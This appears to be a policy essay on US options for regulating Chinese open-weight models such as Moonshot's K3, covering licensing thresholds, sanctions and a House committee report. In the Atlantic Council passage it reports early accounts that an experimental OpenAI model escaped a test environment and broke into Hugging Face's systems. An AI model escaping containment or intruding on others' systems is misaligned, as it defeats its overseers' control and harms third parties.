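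Interconnected sums up the problem as "With revenue comes regulability." Moonshot wrote the clause to earn money, but the clause also gave the US government a way to regulate K3 that it lacked with Kimi K2.5.

The license threshold would also determine who was easiest to stop. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, the effects might look like this:

| Who uses K3 | Deals with Moonshot? | Likely effect of sanctions |
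|---|---|---|
| A retailer that runs it internally | No, beyond the public license | Could argue that it only uses information |
| A host with $15 million in yearly revenue | No, beyond the public license | Could make the same argument |
| Amazon, which sells access to it | Yes, under an agreement | Would have to stop paying Moonshot |
| A company that uses Moonshot's own service | Yes, as a customer | Would have to leave |

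Amazon could keep offering K3 without paying, but that would breach the license. A sanctioned company would struggle to collect damages in the United States, so Amazon would worry mainly about its relationship with the government and would probably drop the model.

Moonshot's other choices are also limited. It could return to a license like K2.5's, which would remove the need for a contract but also eliminate most of the income. Or it could waive payment for American hosts, which would give up revenue from them but keep K3 in use. Either choice would make its models harder to block.

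The November chip rule makes this hold more valuable. Moonshot can no longer easily rent thousands of Nvidia chips to serve its own customers, but Amazon can run K3 on Amazon's machines and pay Moonshot a share of the sales. At 30 percent, hosts would have to sell $500 million of access to K3 for Moonshot to earn the $150 million it had planned to spend in Indonesia. If Washington also blocked those deals, Moonshot would lose one of its best ways of doing without the rented chips.

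Zhipu's license for GLM-5.3 requires the largest hosts to pass a security review. For that review, an American cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon might have to send Zhipu technical details about its systems. Because Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is on the US Entity List, the company could need an export license from the US government to send nonpublic technology.

### Should the government restrict Chinese models?

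The Trump administration has considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* lists an emergency declaration under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a ban on their use in government systems, disclosure requirements, and informal pressure such as hostile congressional hearings. No blanket ban existed as of July 28, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

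The industry has mostly opposed a ban. In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Amazon now earns money from K3. OpenAI's position is more surprising, because it competes with these models and has accused Moonshot of copying its models.

A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version that an American startup has improved. Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, is one such improved version.

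The Atlantic Council also describes how Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to investigate a break-in. According to early accounts, an experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A ban would take such tools away from companies that follow the law, while attackers could keep their copies.

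### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, they examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They also considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

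The committees reached five main findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to trace.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. No American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models.
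4. China is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology, and has begun to charge for it.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss dangerous behavior.

The committees cite threshold licenses as part of the evidence for the fourth finding. They point out that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and warn that depending on a technology can become costly even if it was cheap to adopt. They compare this to Huawei network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove.

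The comparison is only partly convincing. Moonshot can't change the terms of weights it has already published, and a company that dislikes the license for the next Kimi model can often switch to another developer's model with little work. Switching is harder for a company that has trained a Chinese model further and built it into many products. The committees estimate that replacing such models can take months, much less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment. Developers such as Moonshot also have an ordinary commercial reason to charge hosts, whatever the government in Beijing wants.

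The committees' warning about hacking has stronger support. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier its developer had considered too dangerous for general release. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a lag of about five months, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven, so the change is small. The larger problem is that anyone can download the weights and, by the committees' estimate, remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

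The committees made 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Because the ban would apply to particular uses, it would affect K3 and a Chinese model under the MIT License in the same way. The government can impose such a condition on its own contractors without showing that downloading weights is a "transaction".

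Another recommendation, meant to reduce dependence on Chinese models, is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This could unintentionally help Chinese developers enforce their licenses. If American companies had to disclose which models they use, Moonshot could find the companies that owe it a label or an agreement without waiting for a leak like the one that exposed Cursor.

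The American open-weight initiative might do the most to weaken those licenses. If a developer released an American model under Apache 2.0 that was as good as K3, Amazon would have less reason to pay for K3, and banks and government contractors would have an alternative with fewer political risks. The release would also give companies everywhere, including Chinese ones, another strong model to build on.

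### Beijing could limit access too

The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would conflict with the strategy the committees describe, since foreign companies can't become dependent on models they can't get. It would make more sense if Chinese officials now saw the models mainly as a strategic advantage, as American officials did when they tried to control closed weights in 2025.

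A Chinese restriction would affect future models much more than existing ones. K3's weights are already on computers around the world, and neither Beijing nor Moonshot can recall them. But Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing the next Kimi model, or from giving Amazon the help needed to run it. Foreign companies of every size would then lose access, and the $20 million threshold would no longer matter to them.
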